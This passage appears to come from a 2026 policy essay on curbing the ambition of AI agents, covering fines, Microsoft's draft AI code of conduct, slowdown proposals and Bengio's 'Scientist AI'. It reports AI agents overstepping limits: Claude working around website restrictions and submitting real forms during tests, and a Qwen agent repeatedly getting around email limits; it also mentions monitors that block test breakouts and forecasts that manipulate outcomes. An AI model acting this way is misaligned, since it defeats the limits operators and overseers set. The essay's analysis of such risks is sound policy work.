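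Governments could change this by fining owners. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that regulation affects where that is by rewarding some uses and punishing others. Heavier fines for fake invoices or price-fixing would increase c, as in the last row of the first table, but they would work only if someone caught the agent and identified its owner. Fines would also push owners toward agents that obey the law, but not necessarily toward agents that stay small, since a law-abiding agent can still take out loans and open shops.

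The best objection to the fourth premise is that AI companies were already accepting new limits in 2026, some of them after accidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes an automatic monitor that blocks attempts to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

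This shows that accidents can disadvantage a developer, since a test without the live web is presumably less realistic. But the suspension applied to Anthropic's own evaluations, not to its customers. At the end of November, Claude Fable 5.2 was running five companies online for Andon Labs.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September, comes closer to a rule about ambition. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company's own models, called MAI models, would have to stay within the bounds their operators request and could not expand their own goals. Any agents they delegate work to would need limits at least as strict and would have to obey shutdown instructions. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) adds that the models could not hide their reasoning. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft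 Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model would also have to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

Bottleneck Labs' Qwen agent kept finding ways around its email limits. An agent that followed Microsoft's rule would have stopped at the first limit and reported that it couldn't go on.

Still, the draft mostly limits how a model pursues a goal and leaves the choice of goal to the operator. If an owner asked for as much money as possible, the model would have to decide whether opening a second shop expanded that goal or merely served it. Some prohibitions would apply whatever the operator wanted, but they concern dangers such as cyberattacks, deception and resistance to shutdown, which a growing chain of snack shops needn't involve.

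Mustafa Suleyman, who proposed the $1 million test in 2023, leads development of the models the code covers. The test is compatible with the code, because an agent could earn the $1 million within its operator's bounds. This suggests that a company can want strict control over its agents without wanting them to have modest goals.

The code also hasn't influenced any models yet. According to Tilo (2026), in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*, Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation and planned to publish a revised version toward the end of the year, which would guide its models from 2027. The code will face a harder test if customers find that Microsoft's models fail jobs that a rival's models complete by bending a rule. Some businesses would pay for the extra control, but others would probably switch to the rival.

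### Proposals to slow automated AI research

Other proposals would slow the development of more capable models. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve AI, and slower development overall. He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

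These proposals matter here because agents with unlimited goals already seem worthwhile in AI research. A compulsory wait between model generations would interrupt that work, but anyone could still give an agent an unlimited goal during the months when work was allowed. The wait would therefore slow the growth of m without directly protecting agents with limited ambition.

A shared rule could also help companies escape the trap that the two snack shops fell into, since none of them would have to slow down alone. Tilo reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. But competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, notes that AI executives have suggested they would need the government's consent to coordinate a slowdown. Suleyman told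 Herrera that even putting independent evaluators inside AI companies raises unsolved problems, such as finding a neutral organisation to do it.

Political support is uncertain. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that several major developers backed Amodei's first essay, but policymakers' reactions were mixed. Axios reports that President Trump called doomsday scenarios exaggerated and that his adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", a company's use of regulation to protect itself from competitors. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and asks why the industry should be trusted to police itself.

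### Scientist AI and the case for more autonomy

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose avoiding the choice between modest and ambitious agents by building a "Scientist AI" instead of an agent. It would explain the world and answer questions without taking actions of its own. One part would produce theories that might account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Bengio and his colleagues want to use it to speed up science, check the actions of other AI systems, and help people build smarter systems more safely.

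Researchers have proposed several ways to keep an AI system from acquiring aims. One is to train it on an objective that doesn't depend on interacting with the real world. A system rewarded whenever people followed its advice might learn to manipulate them, but a system trained only to explain existing data would have less opportunity to learn this.

Another is to ask it only counterfactual questions, about what would happen if its answers had no influence. Suppose the snack shop's owner asks how many packets of crisps will sell next week. If the system answers "ten", the owner may stock only ten, and the forecast comes true even if customers wanted thirty. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to give answers that make themselves true. The owner should instead ask how many packets would sell if nobody ever saw the forecast.

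The main objection to a Scientist AI comes from Gwern's argument that agents learn faster than tools. A fixed training objective gives up much of that advantage. Customers would also have to carry out the system's suggestions themselves, as Jackson Greathouse Fall did for HustleGPT in 2023.

Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, are building the opposite kind of system with Pion. They argue for autonomy on the grounds that agent-run businesses could make goods cheaper. That argument depends on strong monitoring, and it also helps promote their platform. But cheaper goods would be a benefit, and a Scientist AI would provide less of it if a person had to act on every answer.

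An owner could also turn a Scientist AI into part of an agent, using a loop like BabyAGI's. The owner could ask it for the most profitable next step, have other software carry out that step, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues' precautions might keep the Scientist AI itself free of goals, but they wouldn't stop the owner from giving the whole system a goal.

Checking other systems' actions is probably the easiest of the three uses to sell. A Scientist AI could estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. Owners might pay for this because it would lower p. But a lower p can also lead an owner to drop the ceiling, as the competent agent in the first table shows. If the check covered only harms that cost the owner money, the owner could end up with a more ambitious agent that could still send spam to strangers.
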